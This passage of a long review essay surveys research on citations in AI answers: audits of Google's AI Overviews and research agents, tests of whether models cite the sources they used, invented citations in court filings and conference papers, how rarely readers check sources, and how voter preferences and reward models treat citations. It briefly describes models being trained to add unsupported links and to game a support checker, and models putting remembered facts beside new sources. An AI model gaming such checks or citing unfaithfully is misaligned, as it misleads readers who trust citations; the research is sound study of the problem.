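Part of that figure is an artefact of how the team collected the cited pages. They didn't collect pages from social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube, so a claim that came from a video could be counted as "omitted". If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts were also hard to check, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the team saved them.

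Other choices make the figure look better than a reader's experience would be. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, and the median overview cited eight. A reader could therefore click the link nearest to a claim that had passed and find no support for it. "Vague" claims also passed, including the Oscars end time that the model had to infer from the previous year.

Two human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 labels they checked, and the other two labels overstated the support. But they checked only 20 claims per label, and most claims in the data are labeled "clear". A sample of 20 is too small to rule out that 5% of the "clear" claims lack support, which would raise the overall rate of unsupported claims by about four percentage points.

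Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result for the same product. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic medical conversations. A program called HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements they could check. In a sample of 100 statements, the program found support for 54, while human coders found it for 67. After correcting for this difference, the team estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements had support, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%.

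Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found support for 94.8% of claims in health overviews, though they examined only 74 such overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their own questions were more complex, which may explain part of the difference. But support in their data fell only from 52.2% on the least complex questions to 46.3% on the most complex, much less than the gap between the two studies, and their main conclusions held when they kept only the shorter questions. How support was judged probably matters more, because HallOumi is strict and Agnoli's team checked statements against the pages that Google had attached to them. Checking the attached pages is the more relevant test for a reader who wants to verify a particular sentence about their health.

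Factual statements with no citation made up another 20.8% of everything in the overviews. When these are included and the corrected estimate is used, only about 40% of the factual statements that the team could classify had a supporting citation. That is no better than the roughly 50% that Liu and colleagues found for four search engines in 2023, though the two studies used different questions and judges.

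Support was also unrelated to how well the overviews met the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without any sources scored 40.4% of the available points, and those with sources scored 39.2%. These scores are only limited evidence that unsupported statements are as true as supported ones, because overviews lost most of their accuracy points for leaving things out, and omissions don't show whether the statements that were included are true. Still, among the 2,065 overviews for which the physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% made such a claim, so a health overview can be dangerous regardless of its citations.

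### Research agents

Research agents produce the text with the most citations, and their links mostly work. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined cited reports that 14 models wrote in answer to 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, as judged by a language model. GPT-5.4's links always worked, but the pages supported the facts in 47.7% of cases.

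The judging rules probably make the support rates too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the citation was for only some of them. The judge also considered each source separately, so Page B in the lighthouse example would have failed because it covers only half of its sentence. Uncertain cases counted as failures too. The comparison between working links and supported facts still holds, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

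More searching made support worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on how many times two models could use their search tools:

| Maximum number of tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so the models were still finding pages on the right subject. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. That is plausible, but the judging rules could also contribute. Each cited page has to support the sentence by itself, and a sentence that draws on five pages is more likely to contain something that any one of them lacks.

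Other audits give similar ranges. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across the systems they examined. Fan and colleagues asked models questions about law, medicine, research and programming, with follow-up questions and an instruction to cite sources. Even with the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, the source didn't exist or didn't support the content for about 30% of claims. Without search the rate was about 60%. Fan and colleagues chose questions that would be hard for current models, so everyday questions should produce fewer errors.

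### Correct citations that the model didn't rely on

All of these audits test whether the source supports the sentence. Abbas and colleagues, following Wallat and colleagues, call a citation correct if the source supports the sentence, and faithful if the model also used the source.

To try to measure faithfulness, Khan and Bhuyan ran the four-word test from their Joker example on many more questions, using a model with 7 billion parameters. The model moved its citation to the doctored passage in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did about as badly. Training a model to find the right answer apparently doesn't teach it to cite the passage it used.

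The method is adapted from Wallat and colleagues, whose figure of up to 57% has no control for how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan subtract that rate:

effect of planting = *P*(cites the passage | words planted) − *P*(cites the passage | no words planted)

The correction can reverse the result. In one version of the test, the researchers planted words in passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, but it had cited all of them before, so planting the words had made citations to them less common.

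Khan and Bhuyan's experiment shows that copied words can make a model cite a different source. This doesn't quite establish their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. The model may well have cited the first article because it got its information about Heath Ledger there, even if four copied words in a cartoon summary were later enough to make it cite the summary instead. The false-date experiment by Abbas and colleagues is more direct, because a model that repeats the original date can't have taken it from the altered passages.

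The results also suggest that the problem may grow with model size. Within one family of models, the share of claims that came from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest, which had about 15 billion parameters. But in about a quarter of the cases, the largest model gave both the date in the passage and the date from its memory, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. This is more useful because it shows the reader that there is a discrepancy to check.

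Faithfulness hardly matters for a stable fact such as Ganymede's diameter, but it matters more when facts change. If a model takes last year's dosage from its training data instead of using the page it just retrieved, it will put the old number next to a link to the new one. The citation is then incorrect as well as unfaithful, and a reader who follows the link can catch the error. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that citations matter most to people who rely on AI for information but lack the expertise to assess the documents. They depend on the system to read the source properly because they can't easily do so themselves.

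The problem is harder to spot on disputed questions, even for a careful reader. Suppose ten trials have tested whether a supplement improves sleep, and three of them found a benefit. A model that starts with the claim that the supplement works, and then looks for a page to support it, will cite one of those three. The trial is real and supports the sentence, but the page doesn't mention the other seven.

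## Do readers check the sources, and can anyone else?

Most bad citations are easier to catch than a selectively chosen sleep trial, but only if somebody looks at the source. Few readers of AI answers seem to do so, although estimates range from 1% to more than a third, depending on how researchers measure it.

### How often people open a source

Browsing records are the best evidence of what people do unprompted. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on data from 900 US adults who let an app log the pages they visited in March 2025. The researchers repeated the participants' 68,879 Google searches in April to see what the results pages contained, and 12,593 produced an AI summary. Participants clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of their visits to pages that had one, and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an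 ordinary result on 15% of visits.

The 1% figure is approximate. The researchers kept at most three links from each summary, and a summary from April may have cited different pages from the one a person saw in March, so they probably missed some clicks. But they also counted every click on a page that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results as a click from the summary. The true rate could be a few times higher, though that would still be low.

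Surveys produce much higher figures than browsing records. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, describes a UK survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for the Association of Online Publishers. Of the ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click at least one media link in a response, and the figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview. Reeves writes from the publishers' side, and publishers have an interest in showing that few people click, because they lose visitors when people stop at the AI answer. Even so, the 34% is more than thirty times the rate in the US browsing records for the same Google feature.

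Most of that gap probably comes from asking people what they would do. Someone who clicks a link in one of every hundred summaries may sincerely say that they would click, because they are thinking of an important question. The browsing records also include every trivial search, such as checking when a shop closes, where hardly anyone would want a source.

Comparisons within the survey may be more informative than its overall level. Almost 40% of daily users of AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, said they finish their search inside it, compared with about a quarter of monthly users. Reeves takes this as a sign that habit makes people complacent, though daily users may also ask easier questions. About a third of users wouldn't click on a source they completely distrusted. A similar share wouldn't click on one they completely trusted, because a familiar publisher's name is enough for them.

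Readers rarely opened references even before chatbots. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged clicks on references in the English Wikipedia and found about one for every 300 page views. By that standard, 1% isn't a sharp drop, though the comparison is rough because someone may visit a long Wikipedia article just to look up one date. Clicks were more common on short and low-quality articles, which suggests that many readers opened references to find information the article lacked rather than to check what it said.

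Opening a cited page counts as a check only if the reader then judges whether the page supports the sentence. A person may open it to buy a ticket, watch a video or read more about a subject they like. Even someone who wants to verify the sentence may skim the page, fail to find the passage and give up.

People can also check without clicking. Some systems show the source passage when the reader hovers over a citation. A reader may already know the subject, or may search again and compare the results, which the browsing records would count as another search. The 1% therefore measures only how often people open sources, not how often they check. Ding and colleagues measured checking more directly in an experiment, in which participants checked 9.77% of the answers.

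### When people bother to check

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, watched 21 people use Google and one of three answer engines, which search the web and write answers with citations. The participants had doctorates or were working towards them. They asked questions from their own fields, then questions about public debates such as whether zoos should exist, and said aloud what they were thinking.

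Participants clicked about one source per question in the answer engines and nearly four in Google. That difference is weak evidence about checking, because people click Google's results to get an answer at all. The debate questions are better evidence. Participants clicked an average of 0.48 sources in the answer engines when a question leaned towards their own opinion, and 1.72 when it leaned the other way. The engines tended to take whichever side the question implied, so participants clicked more sources for answers they disagreed with, and errors in answers they agreed with were more likely to go unnoticed.

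One participant said of their usual habit, "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it." Others checked and found statements that were true but didn't appear on the cited page. The participants were experts in a recorded session, and the researchers had encouraged them to click on links, so the general public probably checks less. The study is from 2024 and the products have changed, but there is no obvious reason why that would make people more suspicious of answers they like.

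Peer reviewers for journals and conferences have more reason to check sources than someone asking a chatbot a casual question. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 reviewers in artificial intelligence and human–computer interaction and then surveyed 203. The interviewees checked citations that the paper's argument depended on, such as the earlier work it claimed to improve on, and mostly skipped the background ones. One said that perhaps three to five of a paper's hundred citations were truly important. Several thought that checking references was the authors' job, and another opened them mainly to learn something.

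The survey asked what made checking difficult:

| Obstacle | Reviewers who reported it |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 87.7% |
| Finding the exact passage in the source | 63.1% |
| Mental effort | 47.3% |
| Unfamiliar subject | 43.3% |
| No access to the cited paper | 40.4% |

More time wouldn't remove all of these obstacles, because the source may still be a forty-page paper behind a paywall, in a field the reviewer doesn't know. When Fang and colleagues asked reviewers what tools they would like, 72 wanted help finding the supporting passage, and only 15 wanted a program to confirm that the source exists.

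Conferences don't ask reviewers to do much citation checking either. Of the 188 reviewers who said they read the guidelines, 95 had seen nothing in them about verifying citations, and 14 had seen detailed instructions. Fewer than 5% of the invited researchers completed the survey, and those who did probably care more about citations than their colleagues.

### One reader or a thousand

If so few people check, it matters a great deal how many people read the same text. Suppose 1% of readers open the source of a particular sentence, and half of those notice that it doesn't support the sentence. The 1% is in line with the browsing records and the half is a guess. Each reader then has a 0.5% chance of catching the error. With *n* readers who act independently, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

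*P* = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)ⁿ = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

*P* is about 99% for an article with 1,000 readers and 0.5% for a private chat answer, which has one reader. *P* first exceeds 50% at 139 readers.

This is why a newspaper or an encyclopedia can get by with readers who almost never check its sources. The signalling argument depends on a real risk of exposure, and a large readership creates that risk even if each reader rarely checks. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so nobody else can catch an error on that user's behalf. The company may still learn that its system makes mistakes. If a million answers each had one bad citation, 5,000 users would notice and could complain, but the other 995,000 would be left with wrong answers.

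But the 99% depends heavily on the assumptions. If the article has ten citations and each reader who clicks opens just one at random, the chance of catching a particular bad one falls to about 39%. The guess about noticing could mean that half of the people who look at any given mismatch will see it, as the formula assumes. It could also mean that half of all mismatches are obvious and the other half are invisible to anyone without specialist knowledge. In that case, *P* can't rise much above 50%, however many lay readers check.

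Real readers also influence one another. Fang and colleagues recount the history of a short 1980 letter that reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Other publications have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. Anyone who opened the letter could have seen this limitation, and many of those citing it were presumably experts. But when many colleagues have already cited a source, checking it can seem unnecessary.

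And somebody who notices an error has to report it, to a person who will act on it. Courts come closest to guaranteeing this.

### Invented cases in court

In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer and the judge both have reasons beyond curiosity to check cited cases. The lawyer's client gains if a case turns out not to exist, and the judge may have to follow the cases cited. Either can make an error public.

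The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana personal injury case in which Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations in a motion that either did not appear in the earlier rulings or misrepresented them. A law clerk had already caught other invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer had asked Claude to correct those and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

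The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of such decisions. It covers cases in which the court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-invented material, and a few in which the use of AI is only alleged. The people deciding a case can evidently rely on invented material too. In one entry, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. In another, where the use of AI is only alleged, an Indian tribunal cited several Supreme Court judgments in an insolvency order. The lawyer for a suspended director of the company said only two could be verified, and the Supreme Court ordered an affidavit listing the disputed ones.

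The database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks (2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*) counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. A separate British list, which also includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

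The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. Charlotin told Robert that he mostly credits better models and tools. That is plausible, but part of the fall may disappear because he will probably find more decisions from the recent quarters. The four figures and the 712 from last December add up to about 2,100, and the other 230 or so in his count are presumably older decisions that he found later.

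Nobody knows what share of invented citations the courts catch. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons to think the count is too low. Courts and lawyers miss many invented citations, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most US decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings don't appear in the main legal databases. Charlotin himself thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Without a count of filings written with AI, the database can't show whether there are few cases because lawyers seldom file invented citations or because courts seldom spot them.

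The count is also a poor guide to subtler errors. The lookup tool that Hicks describes finds the case behind a citation, and its version for developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in a database. It would have caught the invented cases that two New York lawyers took from ChatGPT in 2023. But it can't show whether a real case supports the point it is cited for, which takes a careful reading. Finding out whether another court has overturned the case requires another tool.

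### Invented references at conferences

Academic papers are read by experts, but those experts aren't trying to defeat an opponent. At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, at least three reviewers assess each paper. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted in 2025 and confirmed at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them. One paper credited a source to "John Doe and Jane Smith". GPTZero was promoting its own citation checker at the time, so it had an incentive to find many. But anyone can check whether a reference exists, and a rate of about 1% of papers isn't implausibly high.

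In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched all the papers from three major conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist, and half of those came from the most recent conference. Fang's team puts the total at about 17,000 papers, so the rate is a little under 2%.

GPTZero scanned 300 of the roughly 20,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, and listed 50 with a confirmed invented reference. Some of the 50 had average reviewer ratings of 8 out of 10 and would almost certainly have appeared in print. This doesn't show that one in six papers at ICLR has an invented reference, because the 300 may not be typical and submissions include many weak papers that never get accepted.

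The organisers responded by checking references themselves. ICLR (2026) describes a program that searched for each reference in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign paper's title into English, so senior reviewers checked the flagged references and the conference's chairs then checked them all again. The conference rejected papers with confirmed invented references unless their authors appealed successfully. The ACL, which runs one of the language-processing conferences, also rejected papers for invented references in 2026 without sending them through full review.

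Outside AI research, the rates are lower but rising. Topaz's team at Columbia University examined 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), which reprints the university's press release, reports that 1 in 435 papers from early 2026 cited a study that can't be found online, up from 1 in 1,600 in 2023. The same team's figure for medical papers was 1 in 277, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*.

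By the time of the audit, journals had retracted two of the 619 affected science papers. All the papers were public and had presumably been through editors and reviewers. If the thousand-reader calculation is right, somebody should have spotted more of the inventions. Perhaps nobody had looked, or the papers had few readers. People may also have noticed and never told the journal, or journals may have been slow to act.

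### Programs that check

The simplest automatic checker looks for a cited source without checking its content. It searches one or more databases for the title and authors given in a reference and flags the reference if it finds no good match. How often the flags are right depends on how readily the program flags a reference. In the Columbia audit, the program flagged only 1,135 of 21.6 million references. Two experts reviewed a random 400 of those and confirmed 85.8% as fabricated. At that rate, about 160 of the 1,135 were flagged wrongly.

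*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a very different result for papers on computing education. Its search produced 464 suspicious references, but people could confirm only 30 as invented. One of the 30 had the title of a real paper and a list of real, prominent researchers, none of whom had written it. A program that accepts any title it can find would pass that reference, while a stricter one would flag it along with many ordinary typing errors. The study counted only references with provably false details, so some of the other 434 may also have been invented.

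The Columbia program has a low rate of false alarms partly because it checked only references with a digital identifier, and flagged them only when it couldn't find the title. The 85.8% figure doesn't measure how many invented references the program missed. To measure that, someone would have to check a sample of the references that passed.

Comparing a sentence with its source is harder. The program that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues built in 2024 shows the usual steps:

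1. A language model splits the answer into separate statements.
2. Another tool downloads the text of each listed page. This failed for about 15% of the addresses, for example because of a paywall.
3. The model takes every pairing of a statement with a page and decides whether the page supports the statement.
4. The program compares the pairs that have support with the pairs that the answer cites.

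In their example, an answer makes seven statements, lists five sources, and contains seven citations. Four of the citations point to a page that supports the statement, so the answer's citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The model finds ten pairs in which a listed page supports a statement, but the answer cites only four of them. A statement can therefore have the wrong citation even when another page in the list supports it.

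All of this depends on the third step. When people labelled 100 of the pairs by hand, their labels correlated with the model's at 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The researchers called that moderate but used the model because they needed about 80,000 judgments.

The checkers in the 2026 audits seem to have done better. They disagreed with people on 2% of the sampled labels in Xu's study of AI Overviews, about 12% in Fan's and at least 13% in the study of health questions. The tasks differ, and a claim about an Oscar ceremony is much easier to check than one about a research paper, so a checker needs to be tested again on each new subject.

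Even a checker that is right 88% of the time can produce mostly false alarms. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support. At that rate, 110 of 1,000 cited claims would be unsupported. A checker that is right about 88% of both supported and unsupported claims would flag 97 of those 110, but also 107 of the 890 supported claims, so more than half of its 204 flags would be wrong. A reader who saw a red mark on each flagged sentence would soon learn to ignore the marks.

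But the same checker could save a careful person a lot of work. If they judged each claim correctly, they would find 97 of the 110 errors by opening the sources for the 204 flagged claims, compared with about 22 by opening the sources for 204 claims chosen at random.

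## What do citations do to readers who do not check them?

A checker that narrows 1,000 claims to 204 helps only people who plan to open some sources, and most readers open almost none. For everyone else, a citation is a small number at the end of a sentence. If the number alone makes them believe the sentence, a critic could object that markers only replace one unearned reason for trust with another.

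### Random links behind the numbers

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and had them ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The researchers cut each answer to at most three sentences. Participants saw either no citations, one citation or five, shown as bracketed numbers that displayed a web address when hovered over. For about half of the people with citations, the addresses were the top Google results for the answer. The rest got addresses picked at random from other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about mortgages. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

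Answers without citations received an average rating of 7.73, those with one citation 8.10, and those with five 8.17. The difference between one citation and five could easily be chance. Having any citation raised ratings by about 0.4 points, which is small compared with their standard deviation of roughly 2.4. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen cited answer would get a higher rating than an uncited one about 55% of the time.

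In the experiment, ChatGPT wrote every answer before the program looked for citations, so the citations can't have improved the answers. Even a "valid" citation was only a search result that nobody had compared with the text, so the extra trust was unwarranted. Some of that trust may be reasonable outside the experiment, because systems that cite have often searched the web first, and people may have noticed that searching helps.

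Participants rated answers with random citations 0.27 points lower than answers with valid ones, in an analysis that adjusted for age, education, politics and other traits. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that the quality of citations matters to readers. But quality probably had little effect, because a bracketed number looks the same whatever it links to, and participants checked a citation by hovering over it in only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers. If those answers had produced the whole gap, checking a random citation would have had to lower the rating by about 2.7 points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only 0.6 below the average for all cited answers.

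Chance probably explains most of the rest. The researchers assigned each person to one group but analyzed that person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. If two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the true margins of error would be about √(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 1.9 times as wide as the published ones. With that correction, the gain from having citations would still be statistically significant, but the difference between random and valid citations would not.

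Ding and colleagues write in their summary that citations raised trust even when they were random, but they never compared unchecked answers with random citations to answers with no citations. Trust was 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, according to the coefficients in their supplement, and the raw averages suggest a gap nearer 0.26. Either difference could be chance, and both include answers that people did check. Readers who never hover over a citation can't tell a random one from a valid one, so both kinds should raise their trust equally, by something like the 0.4 points found for all cited answers together.

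### One bad link among several

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Each participant read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on questions such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group of 814 saw the answers without links, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable links. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings after reversing the one for bias. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

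Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12. The gain in trust is about 0.08 standard deviations, half the gain Ding and colleagues found. Another group saw an invented percentage of users who had found the answer helpful, and their trust was 0.21 points lower when that percentage was low than when it was high.

Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02 points and willingness to share by 0.01, but neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in trust runs from about −0.05 to +0.01, so even at the lower end, answers with a bad link kept nearly half of the gain in trust. The other links in each answer still worked, so the experiment can't show how people would react if every link were bad. But every link in Ding's random condition was bad, and most participants there didn't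 check them.

One of the Google answers in Li and Aral's study was wrong before anybody altered it. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google listed measures that included raising government spending and cutting taxes, which fight deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral left this answer out of their test of bad links because its original source was already poor. Yet inflation policy was one of only three topics out of nine on which showing links clearly raised trust.

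Participants with links spent about six seconds longer per answer, mostly on the first few. The extra attention doesn't seem to have helped them, since people whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer about as much as people whose first answer had only good links.

Li and Aral also marked doubt by colouring some statements orange, which meant that Google had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. In some answers, they also coloured well-supported statements green. On average, the colours lowered trust by 0.16 points and willingness to share by 0.18. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with orange alone than for answers with both colours.

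They conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but most of the drop seems to have come from answers highlighted only in orange. If those made up between a third and a half of the answers, the two estimates imply that using both colours changed trust by less than 0.05 points.

Lower trust may also have been the right reaction. The researchers marked claims in orange when they had found conflicting evidence, so a careful reader should have trusted those claims less. But they asked only about trust in the answer as a whole, so we don't know whether people lost trust in the orange sentences or in everything. A company that wants people to trust its product still has a reason to show links without marking doubtful claims.

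These experiments support the objection, but they show that citations add to the trust readers already place in fluent text. Ding's participants gave even uncited answers 7.73 out of 10. The gains from citations were also far smaller than the four-point gap between true and fabricated texts that Zhang and colleagues found with the always-correct panel. Both experiments date from early 2024, and people have had much more practice with cited answers since then, which could have made them warier or just more used to seeing citation numbers.

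### Which answers people prefer

Developers often ask people which of two answers is better, without asking how much they trust either. On the website Search Arena, users put a question to two unnamed models with web search and vote for the answer they like more. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed 12,652 votes from March to May 2025 with a standard model of paired contests:

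*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + β*x*))

Here θ_A and θ_B are the general strengths of the two AI models, *x* is how much more of some feature, such as citations, answer A has than answer B, and β is the weight of that feature in people's votes. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the related Chatbot Arena, added such features so that an advantage from writing longer answers, for example, would no longer count as part of a model's strength.

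The number of citations had a weight of 0.21, and length had a weight of 0.33. If these weights are per standard deviation, an answer with one standard deviation more citations would beat an answer from an equally strong model about 55% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer would win about 58% of the time.

Miroyan and colleagues tested whether the quality of the citations mattered by downloading the cited pages for about 780 conversations. A language model then judged whether each page supported the claim it was attached to, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The number of supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and the number of irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27, while contradicting citations had no clear effect. They conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

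That conclusion is plausible, but the near tie is weaker evidence than it looks. A long answer makes more claims and so tends to contain more citations of both kinds, and the team doesn't mention adjusting this analysis for length. For some of the "irrelevant" citations, the page covered a related subject or the claim went slightly beyond the source, so even a reader who opened the page might have accepted the citation.

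Voters did respond to the type of site cited, or to something that went with it. Answers that cited programming sites, blogs or social media did slightly better, and those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. For one question about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia and the winner cited a news outlet's sports pages, which were more up to date. The voter may have noticed the newer content and never looked at the source.

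Researchers seem to have different tastes. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied votes on answers to scientific questions from two collections, SciArena and ResearchQA. Voters in both could open the cited sources. In SciArena, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, and one with more varied citations was 1.8 points more likely to win.

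Hou and colleagues measure variety as −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. Four citations to four different papers score 2, and four citations to the same paper score 0. Eight citations spread evenly over four papers also score 2, because each paper's share is still a quarter.

| | Search Arena | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Users of a public website | 102 researchers | 31 annotators with PhD-level training |
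| Votes analysed | 12,652 | 12,249 | 169 |
| More citations | About +5 points | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| More varied citations | Not measured | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Longer answer | About +8 points | −1.2 points (could be chance) | +21.4 points |

The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning for one standard deviation more of each feature. (The Search Arena figures are conversions of the two weights above, for evenly matched models.)

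The results conflict less than they seem to, because Hou and colleagues hold variety constant when they estimate the effect of more citations. Their −3.5 points therefore apply to an answer with more citations but no more variety, which will often mean that it cites the same papers again. In Search Arena, an answer that cites more sources usually gains variety as well. The effects of citation count and variety add up to −1.7 points in SciArena and +5.2 in ResearchQA for an answer one standard deviation higher on both. The ResearchQA total, which comes from only 169 votes, is close to the Search Arena figure. Hou and colleagues also adjust for length and for how much content one answer has that the other lacks, so their estimate excludes any benefit from the extra information in a longer answer.

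The task also differs. Both models in a SciArena contest worked from the same retrieved papers, so extra citations weren't a sign of a better search, as they could be in Search Arena. One Perplexity model there won 63.9% of its contests when it took in a large amount of search material and 57.6% when it took in less. SciArena answers also name authors and years in the text, so four references in a row fill most of a line, whereas a bracketed number takes almost no space.

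Expertise and access to sources may also matter, but there is less evidence for them. Nobody reports how often the researchers opened a paper, and the highly educated participants whom Narayanan Venkit and colleagues watched seldom opened sources for answers they agreed with. Experts may not need to open a paper they already know, since they can recognise it from its authors and year.

The ResearchQA voters did penalize visible mismatches between the citation numbers in an answer's text and its reference list. An answer with one standard deviation more of these mismatches was 10.1 points less likely to win. All of these votes are correlational evidence. To separate the effects of expertise and access, researchers would have to show the same answers to experts and laypeople, with working links for only half of each group.

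### When votes become a training signal

Votes like these can affect how AI models write, as well as how people rank them. In a common method, developers first train a reward model, a program that scores answers. It learns to give a higher score to the answer that people preferred, usually with the same kind of formula as above:

*P*(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Here *r* is the score. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Voters rarely give reasons, so the reward model has to infer what they liked from the votes.

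If a reward model learned exactly the weights from Search Arena, one standard deviation more supporting citations would add 0.29 to an answer's score, and the same increase in irrelevant citations would add 0.27. If two answers differed only in which of these increases they had, the one with more supporting citations would win 50.5% of the time. Training would therefore reward adding links much more than checking that they support the text, even though finding a supporting page takes more work than finding one on roughly the right subject.

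(The comparison is rough, because the two kinds of citation may vary by different amounts. A standard deviation could be four supporting citations but only two irrelevant ones, in which case each irrelevant citation would earn more than each supporting one.)

Adjusting for the number of citations, as LMSYS adjusts for length, would remove the reward for padding, but also most of the reward for good citations, because the adjustment treats both the same. To separate them, the developers would need to know which citations support the text, and then they could reward support directly.

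Language models often replace human voters because people are slow and expensive. Hou and colleagues had four open models choose between the same pairs of answers, without access to the sources. On ResearchQA, all four penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list less strongly than the human voters did.

The team then altered the reference list of one answer in each pair without changing the answer's text. Shuffling the words in each title, or giving each reference a wrong year, made the models 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the links so that each title led to a different paper on the list reduced the likelihood by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was statistically significant for just two of the models. Training a system on such choices would strongly reward tidy references but do little to reward links that lead to the right papers.

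Preference training may be one reason research agents' links work much more often than they support the text, but none of these studies trained a model on the votes and then measured its citations. The effect on citations would also depend on who votes. Training on votes from the researchers in SciArena would teach a model to cite less often but more widely.

Miroyan and colleagues warn that votes can diverge from factual accuracy, and they suggest combining them with measures of whether citations support claims. Hou and colleagues recommend clear instructions on judging citations, tools that show human voters the relevant passage, and access to the sources for AI judges. These steps would help only if voters or judges used the sources. A program that measures support would also need to be accurate, or the model would learn to score well on it without citing sources that support its claims.

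### What a check changes

One reply to the objection is that readers can check a citation, unlike fluency. In Ding's experiment, when people hovered over a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. This suggests that a bad citation stops raising ratings once readers look at it.

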